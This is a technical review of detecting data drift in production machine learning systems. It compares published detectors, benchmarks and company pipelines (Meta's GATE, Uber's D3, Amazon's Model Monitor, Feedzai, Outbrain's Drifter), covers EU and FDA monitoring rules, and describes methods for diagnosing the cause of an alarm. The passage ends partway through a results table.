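The cost formula weights every false alarm equally, but the thousandth in a day does more harm than the first because people have stopped reading the alerts by then. In interviews with machine learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), the most common complaint was about alerts that came when the model was performing adequately. One engineer said that people were "getting bombed with these alerts". Engineers grew tired of them and silenced them, which could hide real drops in performance.

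Fatigue typically set in during on-call shifts of 7 or 14 days, when one engineer was responsible for the models. New team members dreaded these shifts most, because telling which alerts matter takes knowledge of the system. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), describes one company's plan to filter alerts with another model, using how often an engineer had acted on alerts of the same type. Such a filter could reduce noise but would learn to hide a type of alert that is usually false but occasionally serious.

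Surveys confirm the complaint but don't show how common it is. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Only 34% of participants answered the question about their difficulties with monitoring, and those who did mentioned fatigue from false alarms and trouble choosing thresholds. About 40% of participants said that finding and fixing a problem takes from three days to more than a week. For teams like these, waiting an extra day for a more reliable alarm may add little to the total delay.

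### Blocking bad data at Meta

False alarms do more harm when a detector acts automatically. Models at Meta retrain automatically every few hours or days on the newest data, and engineers often need longer than that to fix a bug, so a model can learn from corrupted data in the meantime. The usual check before release doesn't catch this, because the held-out data used to test the new model contain the same corruption. Performance can drop again once the bug is fixed, since the model has adapted to the corrupted data.

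In *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) built a system to detect broken data before retraining. They aimed to block only the days whose data would make a retrained model perform worse. With tens of thousands of columns, some are almost always broken, but a model can tolerate many of these faults. Blocking every suspicious day would also make the model in use go stale.

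Meta first encouraged its engineers to set an alert for any column whose share of filled-in values dropped by more than 30%. The alerts were so often false that engineers silenced them. Some engineers got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took so much work that they eventually abandoned the method.

The replacement, called GATE, works from summaries because a single day's data can take up several petabytes.

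1. For each column and day, it stores six statistics: the share of filled-in values, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share taken by the most common value, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's.
2. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its average over the previous seven days.
3. It groups columns whose statistics have moved together over about a month, and averages the deviations within each group.
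4. It compares the resulting list of numbers with the lists for earlier days, leaving out days known to be bad. If even the most similar earlier days are unusually far away, it raises an alert.

Keeping each day of the week separate lets the system compare a Saturday with earlier Saturdays instead of with an average week. Grouping near-duplicate columns, such as whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds, stops them from setting off many alerts at once.

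Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 columns. They measured its *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, at the threshold that caught 90% of the days when performance dropped. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, or 2.1 times overall. They also report that on-call engineers had less alert fatigue, but they don't give the number of alerts before and after.

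These ratios are based on few failures. By the strictest of three definitions, 17% of days in the first dataset were failures, or about five days, so catching 90% meant catching all five. The researchers also picked the threshold on the same days they used to measure precision, which a team monitoring a live model can't do. In the second dataset, 44% to 59% of days were failures, depending on the definition. An alert every day would have been right about half the time, so the detector had little room to improve on that.

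### How to test a detector

Few published monitoring methods come with evidence that they work in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), covers 78 sources that present a method or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production. A team therefore has to test a detector on its own data, in three ways.

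Testing should start by running the detector on data without a shift and counting the alarms. Shuffling a stream of past data removes any drift, but it also removes the weekly cycles and the dependence between neighbouring observations that cause many false alarms in practice. A detector that raises few alarms on shuffled data should also be tested on data from a period with no known shift, kept in its original order. Very low false-alarm rates take a lot of data to confirm. If $n$ independent tests produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without an alarm, which is 30 days of daily tests on 100,000 monitors.

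Next, the team can inject shifts of known type and size. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) do this with real data in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffle a dataset, choose a random starting point in its second half, and alter the data after it. One alteration relabels a class, another reorders the columns, and two others drop some of the cases. For a gradual shift, the share of altered cases rises steadily from zero to one. An alarm counts as correct if it comes after the shift starts and no later than a fixed time after the shift is complete. They repeat this 50 times for each dataset and type of shift.

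Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of the detector's power. If the true power is 80%, the estimate will often be off by as much as 11 percentage points. With 400 runs, that error falls to about 4 points.

The injected shifts also have to be realistic. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) trained a model on several periods of real data to predict the label from the input and the period. By combining inputs from one period with the labelling rule learned from another, they could change only the inputs (pure covariate shift) or only the rule (pure concept shift). On standard artificial datasets, drift sharply reduced the performance of all five types of model they tried, and concept shift did more damage than covariate shift. On streams built from real data, the effects were much weaker, and covariate shift did slightly more damage for every type except one.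 A detector that looks useful on artificial streams may be catching a kind of harm that is less common in practice.

Finally, the team can replay past incidents, giving the detector only the data that were available at the time. This tests it on real faults, but there are usually few of them. If a detector catches 8 of 10 incidents, its true detection rate could be from 44% to 97%. The record also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, so the replay probably overstates how well the detector does on subtle faults.

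The results should list power and delay separately for each size of shift. A detector that catches every large shift and no small ones gets the same average as one that catches half of each, but a team worried about a broken pipeline would prefer the first, and a team worried about a slow decline would prefer the second. The results should also give the detection rate beside each delay figure, because the average delay covers only detected shifts, so a detector that catches only the obvious cases can look fast. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring* tested a method for checking medical images with control charts in a two-month simulation at 100 images a day. The method passed, but the shifts included a change from adult to child patients and from chest X-rays to other kinds of image. Success on changes that large is weak evidence that the method would detect subtler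 ones.

### Benchmarks of tools and detectors

Two programs can give different results when they run a test of the same name on the same data. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) compared the free tools Evidently AI, NannyML and Alibi Detect on building data. In one dataset, a room's ventilation had switched from constant to variable. Evidently AI and Alibi Detect ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the carbon dioxide readings and found very strong evidence of drift. NannyML, which divides the data into periods, used the same statistic but raised an alarm for only 20% of them.

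The difference lies mainly in the thresholds. The first two tools raise an alarm at a p-value below 0.05. By default, NannyML raises one when the statistic is more than three standard deviations from its average in the reference data, so it allows for normal variation between periods, as Feedzai's system does. In the second dataset, on the heating of a university building, average heating use rose by 5% and the average outdoor temperature fell from 6.2 to 5.6 °C. Evidently AI's p-value for heating use was about 10⁻³⁵, but NannyML's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised no alarm.

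Müller and colleagues count that lack of an alarm as an error. Whether they are right depends on how much harm the change would have done, which the comparison didn't measure. Other NannyML tests flagged every period in both datasets, so the choice of statistic matters as well as the choice of tool.

Evidently AI's default alarm for a whole dataset would also suit some teams badly, because it goes off only when more than half of the columns have drifted. A fault in a single column, like Uber's missing fare component, would not trigger it. Users can change the threshold.

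Cerqueira and colleagues used their procedure to rank 14 detectors on seven datasets, by a score that combines precision with the share of shifts detected. SEED and STEPD, which both monitor the model's errors, were the most consistent. Gradual shifts were harder to detect than abrupt ones. A detector that used only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the order of the columns changed abruptly, but its average rank was 13.1 when the label of a class changed.

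Most detectors also did better after tuning. To keep the comparison fair, Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. A team can do the same by tuning on some models and testing on others. In the benchmark, every label arrives immediately and the model keeps learning from new cases, so the rankings may not hold for a fixed model whose labels arrive late.

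*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) tested seven label-free detectors on eleven real data streams. Only one stream, of insect measurements, had change points known well enough to score the detectors directly. The Discriminative Drift Detector, which uses a domain classifier, had the best combined score on that stream.

| Detector | Changes missed, out of 5 | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
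|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative Drift Detector | 3 | 92 observations | 20,664 observations |
| BNDM | 0 | 146 observations | 4,927 observations |

The Discriminative Drift Detector got a combined score about three times as high as BNDM's, although it missed most of the changes. A team that must not miss a shift would prefer BNDM. Both results come from the best of hundreds of settings tried on the same stream, so either detector would probably do worse on new data.

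On the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a model that started afresh after each alarm. Up to a point, accuracy rose with the number of alarms, whether or not they were correct, so this measure rewards detectors for false alarms.

### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

One of the largest tests on a natural shift comes from a hospital group in Ontario. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a model that looks for 14 conditions. The main detector applied a kernel test to autoencoder features combined with the model's outputs. It compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, moving both periods forward in time.

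The detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, and later the end of the first wave, each time with a delay. The model's score for ranking patients by risk, averaged over 14 conditions, stayed almost flat throughout. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but the result also means that the shift was benign by this measure. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the score did not measure how the model handled it. An average can also hide a decline in one condition, and in further experiments the scores for individual conditions did move more than the averages.

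The detector's false-alarm rate is uncertain, because Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing.

They also created artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but it took 30% for patients aged 65 and over. This is partly because the two groups started with different shares. Young patients made up 6% of the total, so the replacement nearly doubled their share to about 11%. Older patients already made up 62%, and replacing 30% raised that only to about 73%. The size of an injected shift should therefore be stated as the change in the group's share. Group size does not fully explain the difference, though, because the pattern did not hold for inpatients and outpatients.

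In these experiments, the model's outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the outputs and image features together. Roschewitz and colleagues, by contrast, found that output scores missed changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. The 14 outputs in the Ontario study may carry more information about who the patients are than a single-task model's output does.

Larger samples made the detector much more sensitive. With 4,000 images, it found a shift towards male patients once 40% of the sample had been replaced, but with 500 it missed the shift even at 50%. The COVID-19 test used only 500 images per period, so it could detect the pandemic but would probably have missed many smaller changes. The hospitals produced about 4,000 usable images a month on average, so collecting enough for the more sensitive test would take about a month.

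## Building drift detection into a production system

A drift detector in production is a pipeline that records the data a model receives, reduces the data to statistics, compares the statistics with a reference, alerts someone if they differ too much, and keeps a record. Four companies have described such pipelines in enough detail to compare their choices.

Uber built D3 after the fares incident to find missing or corrupted columns across its datasets. Amazon sells a monitoring service to customers who run models on its cloud. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes that service after more than two years of use. Conde and colleagues' Feature Monitoring system at Feedzai checks payment data, for which fraud labels may take weeks to arrive. The advertising company Outbrain needed a monitor for models that update every few minutes, and *Drifter* (Škrlj,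 Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) explains how it built one.

### Recording inputs and outputs

Recording a model's inputs and outputs must not slow the model down. In Amazon's Model Monitor, the server that answers requests writes each input and output to its own disk, and a separate program uploads the files once enough data has accumulated or enough time has passed. The analysis runs on other machines. Nigenda and colleagues compared servers with recording on and off, and found that processor and memory use differed by less than 1%.

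Customers can save storage by recording a sample of requests instead of all of them. Recording 10% makes the standard error of an average about 3.2 times as large, which matters little if the model receives many requests but a lot if it receives few.

To measure errors, the pipeline also has to match each prediction with a label that may arrive much later. Model Monitor's customers attach an identifier to each request and upload the label with the same identifier. A separate job joins the predictions and labels and stores the result for other tools to use.

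The data a server receives may not be in the form the model uses. A request may arrive compressed, or with categories that the software has yet to convert into numbers. Almost half of Model Monitor's customers therefore run their own code on the data before or after the analysis. Outbrain's Drifter could read raw tables, but its users wanted to explain what had gone into their models, so the engineers made it closely follow the models' own data preparation. A monitor that reads only raw tables cannot detect faults in that preparation.

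Uber's D3 reads stored tables, so it does not compare a model's training data with its live inputs. In 2023, Uber was still planning to make that comparison.

### Computing the statistics

D3 runs one job per dataset per day. For each important column, it computes statistics such as the percentage of missing values and zeros, the mean and several percentiles. Even two statistics for each of 50 columns in 1,000 datasets require 100,000 monitors.

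At first, each dataset needed more than 200 database queries. Uber's engineers cut this to eight by merging queries that read the same rows, so that one pass over the table produces many statistics. The average computing cost per dataset fell from \$1.50 to \$0.01. If that is the cost of one daily run, monitoring 1,000 datasets costs \$10 a day instead of \$1,500.

A busy model runs on many servers, each of which receives only part of the data. Model Monitor handles this with *sketches*, small summaries that a program can update with each new value and later merge. The sketch for a mean contains a count and a sum. If one server has 1,000 outputs that add up to 300 and another has 3,000 that add up to 1,500, the merged sketch gives 1,800/4,000 = 0.45. Averaging the two servers' means, 0.3 and 0.5, would wrongly give 0.4. Hourly sketches merge the same way into daily or weekly ones.

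No sketch can give an exact median without storing all the values, but an approximate median is usually enough. To keep the error below a fraction $\epsilon$ of the ranks, the sketch that Nigenda and colleagues use needs space proportional to $1/\epsilon$, while a random sample needs space proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. For an error of one percentile, the sketch stores on the order of 100 values, compared with 10,000 for the sample. Model Monitor keeps a random sample as well, for statistics that have no sketch.

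Model Monitor can also track *feature attributions*, scores for how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. It ranks the features by attribution in the new data and calculates

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $f_i$ is the feature ranked $i$-th in the training data, $f'_i$ is the one ranked $i$-th in the new data, and $a$ is the attribution in the training data. A score of 1 means that the ranking has not changed, and the service raises an alert below 0.9. This is a lenient limit. If three features have attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two swap places, the score is 0.91 and there is no alert. A complete reversal gives 0.81.

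### Batches, streams and window length

A daily batch job is simple and can wait for late data. When a dataset fills slowly, for example, D3 analyses the data from some days earlier. But a model that updates every few minutes can learn from a day of bad data before a daily job starts. Model Monitor analyses data every hour, with a random delay of up to 20 minutes so that customers' jobs do not all start at once.

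Feature Monitoring can update with every transaction without storing the transactions. It keeps one histogram for each feature, with counts that decay over time. When a transaction arrives, the system multiplies every count by $2^{-\Delta t/\tau}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time since the previous transaction and $\tau$ is the *half-life*, then adds 1 to the bin that contains the new value. Extra bins count missing values and values outside the range of the reference data. Conde and colleagues' largest dataset has 615 features. With 103 bins per feature, the histograms take up about half a megabyte, regardless of how many transactions the system processes.

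The half-life serves as the window length. Suppose that a fault blanks out 10% of a column, traffic is steady, and the alarm sounds when the share of missing values in the histogram has risen by two percentage points. The alarm then takes a little over two days to sound with a half-life of one week, and nearly ten days with a half-life of 30 days. In Conde and colleagues' tests on four sets of card transactions, lengthening the half-life from a week to a month reduced the typical number of separate alarms per feature, because the histogram no longer reacted to brief changes.

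### Fixed or rolling reference

A *fixed reference* is a sample from one period, such as the training data. A *rolling reference* moves forward in time, so the detector compares new data with the recent past. Model Monitor and Feature Monitoring use fixed references. Drifter's alert rules use a rolling reference, comparing a feature's current statistic with its value a chosen interval earlier.

A rolling reference adapts to accepted changes automatically, but it can also hide slow drift completely. Suppose 2% of a column's values are missing and the share starts to rise steadily. A detector that raises an alarm only when the current week exceeds the reference by more than two percentage points may never raise one, because the reference rises too.

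| Reference | Share rises 0.5 points a week | Share rises 0.25 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from before the rise | Alarm in week 5 | Alarm in week 9 |
| Average of the previous 13 weeks | Alarm in week 5 | No alarm |
| Previous week | No alarm | No alarm |

After a year at the slower rate, 15% of the values are missing, and neither rolling reference has triggered an alarm. Once the drift has lasted longer than the window, the gap between the current value and a rolling reference equals the weekly rise multiplied by the reference's average age. The previous 13 weeks have an average age of seven weeks, so a rise of 0.25 points a week produces a gap of at most 1.75 points.

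A fixed reference detects gradual drift, but it has to be replaced after every accepted change, and seasonal changes will trigger alarms if it covers only part of the year. Using the training data as the reference reveals a mismatch between training and live use on the first day. However, if the team deliberately changed the mix of cases for training, for example by including more fraud, the monitor will report that difference every day. Using an earlier period of live data avoids this problem, provided the model was working well at the time.

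Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, a later engineering post that covers changes made in 2025, describes a newer monitor called Hue that lets teams choose training data, evaluation data or past live data as the reference. Because the statistics take so little compute, a team can use both last week as a reference to catch sudden faults and a fixed period to catch slow drift.

### Forecasts that allow for trend and season

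Suppose 2% of a column's values are missing on weekdays and 4% at weekends. A fixed limit of 3% causes an alarm every Saturday, while a limit of 5% misses a doubling on a Tuesday. D3 instead predicts the range in which each statistic should fall each day. To make these predictions, it computes the statistics for the 90 days before a dataset joins the system and uses Prophet, a forecasting program, to fit a trend and repeating cycles to them.

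Uber found that the predicted range could be too narrow and cause many false alarms, so D3 sets wider alerting limits around it. For example, if the predicted range for a Tuesday is 1.5% to 2.5%, the alerting limits might be 1% and 3%. The limits move with the forecast, so nobody has to readjust them.

Ninety days of history, about 13 weeks, is enough to learn a weekly cycle but not a yearly one. Once a steady decline is part of that history, the forecast extends it, so each day's value is close to the prediction. D3's forecasts can therefore hide slow drift even more than an ordinary rolling average does. This matters less for D3's main purpose of catching broken pipelines, which usually cause a sudden jump.

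Faults in the history also distort later forecasts. Users can mark an alert as true or false, and D3 then excludes the data that triggered true alerts from its forecasts. If nobody marks a real fault, its data stay in and may widen the limits.

Some statistics vary too erratically to forecast well. A separate job measures each monitor's forecast error and switches off alerts where the error is large. This limits false alarms but leaves those columns unprotected. A team that adopts this method should keep a list of the monitors with alerts switched off, since some may cover important columns.

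Feature Monitoring accounts for cycles without a forecast by estimating from the reference period how much each feature normally varies. It ignores the day of the week, so it raises no alarm when Tuesday's data look like a typical Saturday's. The reference period also needs to be long enough to include the cycle. Conde and colleagues used reference periods of six weeks to ten months, so none covered a full year.

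Model Monitor's default rules are simpler. A job summarises a baseline dataset once and suggests limits, and the service compares each hour's data with that baseline. One test checks whether the mean has moved by more than a tolerance, after allowing for chance. Another finds the histogram bar whose share of the data has changed most. Nigenda and colleagues chose these tests because customers without statistical training can understand the tolerance.

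However, the tolerance has to cover the whole daily cycle, because data from three in the morning and from midday are compared against the same baseline. The test on single bars can also miss a large change spread over many bars. If a histogram has 100 equal bars and every value in the lower half moves evenly into the upper half, no bar changes by more than one percentage point, even though the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would be 0.5. The test on the mean would normally catch this change.

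### Whole population or segments

D3 monitors each dataset as a whole, by city, and by combinations of app version and operating system, because faults in Uber's data tend to start in one of these segments. Uber acknowledges that splitting the data this way requires more computation, since 100 monitors in each of 200 cities produce 20,000 series for a single dataset.

Daily statistics are also noisier in cities with fewer sessions. If 2% of a column's values are normally missing, the daily share has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points in a city with 20,000 sessions and 1 point in a city with 200. With alert limits at three standard deviations, the share would have to rise by about 0.3 points in the large city and 3 points in the small one to trigger an alert. A team can reduce the noise by grouping small cities together or using a longer window for them.

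New app versions are harder to monitor because they have no history from which to forecast, yet they are the most likely to contain a new bug. Comparing a new version with the previous one on the same day avoids this problem and removes seasonal effects. The first users of a new version may differ from other users, though, so the limits have to allow for some difference between versions.

D3 supported only these fixed segments in 2023, but Uber planned to add combinations of up to five columns. Uber says Hue can split data by region, by the program that requests the prediction, or by any custom attribute.

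### Sending alerts and keeping records

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. D3 sends its alerts to the engineer on call for the dataset and shows them on the dataset's page in Uber's internal catalogue, where anyone about to use the data can see them. Model Monitor publishes its results as ordinary cloud metrics, so customers can reuse their existing alarms. Feature Monitoring ranks the features that have moved furthest from their reference.

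At Outbrain, each team runs its own copy of Drifter for its own model, and all the copies send their statistics to one shared database. Teams can then set their own alerts while the infrastructure group looks for problems that affect everyone. Each copy originally had its own display, but the engineers dropped this design because users wanted to define new measures over long periods and every copy had to store its own history.

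Drifter now discards the raw output once it has computed the statistics. This saves space, but an engineer who thinks of a better statistic after an incident can't compute it for earlier data unless those data are stored elsewhere. Model Monitor keeps the recorded requests, which allows any later analysis but costs more and may mean storing personal data for longer. Keeping statistics for years, a small random sample for months and the full data for a few days is a reasonable compromise.

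Stored statistics also need correcting when engineers repair faulty data. At Uber, they ask D3 to recompute the affected days, and D3 batches these requests every two hours to avoid processing the same table repeatedly. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) adds that records should show how both data and models changed over time, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Each statistic should therefore be stored with the model version, reference and alarm limit in use at the time.

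### How well the systems have worked

By February 2023, D3 was monitoring more than 300 of Uber's most important datasets. Uber reports that the average time to detect a fault fell more than 20-fold, to two days, and that D3 found more than six production issues. Uber estimates savings of tens of millions of dollars. Adding a dataset used to take days of discussion with its owners, but D3 now selects the most-used columns and suitable statistics automatically in a few seconds.

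These are the company's own figures, the number of incidents is small, and the average covers only detected faults. Uber also reports 95.23% accuracy for one type of table, without defining what it means by accuracy. Twenty correct alerts out of 21 would give that figure, so this sample may be small too.

According to Uber's post on Hue, the system processes data as a stream and finds anomalies within minutes, and model performance problems that used to last for days are now found within hours. The post gives no false-alarm rate and no new figures for D3.

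Nigenda and colleagues measured how reliably Model Monitor detects a change in a fairness metric, the difference between two groups in the share of favourable outcomes. They used US census records and repeated each test 100 times. With about 2,000 records, the alarms were almost always right. With about 200, they were right more than 80% of the time when the metric was acceptable or far outside the limits, and slightly less often in between.

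They considered 200 records good enough for the default setting. This looks optimistic for a monitor that runs every hour, because a false-alarm rate just under 20% would mean four or five false alarms a day. However, the test was hard because the acceptable value was only about 10% inside the limit. A metric well within its limits would cause fewer false alarms.

The main lessons from Amazon's customers were about convenience. About one in six customers interviewed preferred a graphical interface to writing code. The service works without code only for tables. Customers with images or text have to supply their own analysis program, and only one in three customers choose to supply one. For similar reasons, the developers of Feast, an open-source system that stores model inputs and supplies them for training and prediction, built monitoring into Feast itself. Their earlier data checks had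 required extra software and custom code.

The evidence for Feature Monitoring comes from a few cases. At one merchant, billing ZIP codes went missing from some transactions, and the team noticed only months later. When Conde and colleagues ran their system on the same data, it raised an alarm within days. It also flagged a surge in card registrations that the team did not know about. Nobody had set it to count registrations, but it detected changes in related features. In a third test, the researchers changed 10% of the amounts in a public dataset from dollars to cents, and the warning signal began to strengthen immediately. They picked cases with a known fault, so these results do not show how many of the system's other alarms were false.

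Drifter has the weakest evidence on detection but the clearest on computing requirements. Each copy needs less than one gigabyte of memory and two processor threads, even when it receives millions of records every ten minutes. Škrlj and colleagues describe one incident in which the share of filled-in values showed that an important feature had temporarily disappeared. They found that simple differences between two points in time were usually informative enough, but they don't report detection or false-alarm rates.

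| System | Built for | Reference | Analysis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Broken columns in many large tables | Forecast from recent history | Daily | Can learn slow drift as a trend |
| Model Monitor | Customers without their own monitoring tools | Fixed | Hourly | No default allowance for daily cycles |
| Feature Monitoring | Fast payment streams with late labels | Fixed, with its normal variation | Per transaction, with daily tests | Tolerates whatever varied in the reference period |
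| Drifter | Models that update every few minutes | Value at an earlier time | Near real time | Misses slow drift, and users must set limits |

A daily job like D3's, plus a second comparison against a fixed period, is a sensible start for most teams with tabular data. Streaming is worth the extra work when a model can do serious damage, or learn from bad data, within hours.

### What the law requires

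Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and some safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text (Council of the European Union, 2026) requires providers to base their monitoring on a written plan included in the system's technical documentation, and it postpones the main rules for high-risk systems. The first two dates below come from the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and the others come from the official text.

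| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act began to apply in general |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |
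| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

It is unclear whether the monitoring duty already applies. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and the duty is in Article 72, which belongs to a different chapter. *European Union*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology laws, therefore treats the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to say which systems Article 72 could cover.

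High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. The amended article does not define a significant change, so a provider that retrains an older model after a drift alarm would have to judge whether the exemption still applies.

US medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a gradual loss of accuracy may never cause a reportable event. The agency's main advice on monitoring AI devices is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft whose recommendations are not binding. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the topics it will finish if resources allow. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots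 next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get approval in advance for specified changes to an AI device. A manufacturer that expects drift can include retraining in the plan so that it doesn't need a new application each time it retrains the model.

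The agency is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments, including on how to monitor these devices once they are on the market. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the request drew more than 500 responses with widely differing advice.

The FDA has also commissioned its own monitoring system. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has had no central way to track how they perform after deployment.

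## Finding the cause of an alarm and choosing a response

After an alarm, a team first has to find out whether the conditions the data describes have changed or only how the data is recorded. In the music streaming example, if recorded activity fell because subscribers are listening less, the team may need to recalibrate or retrain the model, but if it fell because a table join failed, they may need to repair the join instead.

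### How a wrong guess distorts the estimate

The cause matters before anyone chooses a remedy, because methods that estimate a model's performance without labels often assume either a change in behaviour or a pipeline fault. Leest and colleagues compared two such methods. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to labelled reference cases that resemble current ones. It assumes that cases with the same recorded features have the same outcomes as before, which suits a change in behaviour. *Optimal transport* pairs current cases with reference cases and uses the reference labels. It assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not, which suits a pipeline fault.

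Suppose 10% of subscribers normally have no recorded activity. Of these, 60% leave, compared with 10% of everyone else, so 15% leave overall. Then half of the active subscribers lose their records, and 55% of all subscribers show no activity. Importance weighting treats them all as inactive and predicts that 37.5% of all subscribers will leave. That would be right if the subscribers with missing records had stopped listening, but if the records are missing because of a failed join, the true figure is still 15%.

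Leest and colleagues estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts cancellations. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the model's precision with the share of departing subscribers it finds. They simulated a change in behaviour by including more users with low activity, and a failed join by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 random draws.

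| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording (failed join) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but did worse than a baseline that assumes no change when the assumption failed. Neither method beat the baseline when both changes were present. The baseline's error was smallest in this case, perhaps because the two changes pushed the F1 score in opposite directions. A team can't count on changes offsetting each other this way.

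### Telling the two causes apart

If an older data pipeline still works, a team can run the same period's data through both it and the live pipeline. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mind the Performance Gap* with a model that predicts which inpatients at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop a *C. difficile* gut infection. They had trained the model on a research database, which typically receives records between a day and a week late. The live version used a faster pipeline that delivered records in less than eight hours.

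| Data | Score for ranking patients (higher is better) | Error of the probabilities (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live pipeline | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows use the same pipeline, so the difference comes from the passage of time. The last two cover the same patients, so the difference comes from the pipeline. The ranking did not get worse over a year that included the pandemic, but the live pipeline lowered the score by 0.016. The overall drop in ranking was small enough to be chance. Almost all of the extra error in the probabilities came from the passage of time rather than the pipeline.

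Ötles and colleagues then looked for which part of the live pipeline was responsible. They replaced one group of live features at a time with the database's version and measured the ranking score again. In data from the first half of the study, replacing the medication history raised the score from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other group added more than 0.005. They also found 46 hospital stays for which the two pipelines gave very different risk scores. In 41 of these, the live pipeline had failed to run on many days.

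Most teams have no second pipeline, so they have to trace the shift through the system. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes an order for this search. The team first looks for the subsystem whose output changed although its inputs did not, which also determines who should investigate. It then looks inside that subsystem for a faulty component, such as a stale table. If it finds none, it checks whether an outside change explains the shift. For example, if overall activity has fallen but is unchanged within each age group, a different mix of ages is the likely reason.

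If the search finds no cause, an internal fault is still possible. The proposal is a research plan, so its value in practice is unknown. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, adds misuse of the model as another possible cause to check.

### Estimating what a repair would gain

A large system may have several faults at once, and the most obvious one may not be worth fixing first. Leest and colleagues estimate the benefit of each repair by recreating the faults in older labeled data.

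1. The pipeline records how it produced each feature, for example whether a join succeeded, how old a table was, or which version of the code ran. The team compares these records with those from the reference period to find new faults.
2. The team recreates the faults in the reference data. If age is now missing in 60% of cases, it blanks out age in 60% of the reference cases and fills the gaps the way the live pipeline does. If a table is stale, it substitutes an equally old copy.
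3. It reweights the reference cases to match the current population, using only data that the faults have not affected.
4. It runs the model on these altered cases and compares the answers with the known labels. The result estimates the model's current performance.
5. It undoes one fault and runs the model again. The improvement estimates what that repair would gain.

Leest and colleagues tested this by adding six kinds of fault to real datasets, including missing fields, delayed updates and changed calculations. The table shows the average error in estimating the current F1 score.

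| Data and fault | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers, missing values | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.068 |
| Subscribers, stale data | 0.114 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| Subscribers, changed calculations | 0.113 | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| Loan defaults, missing values | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 |

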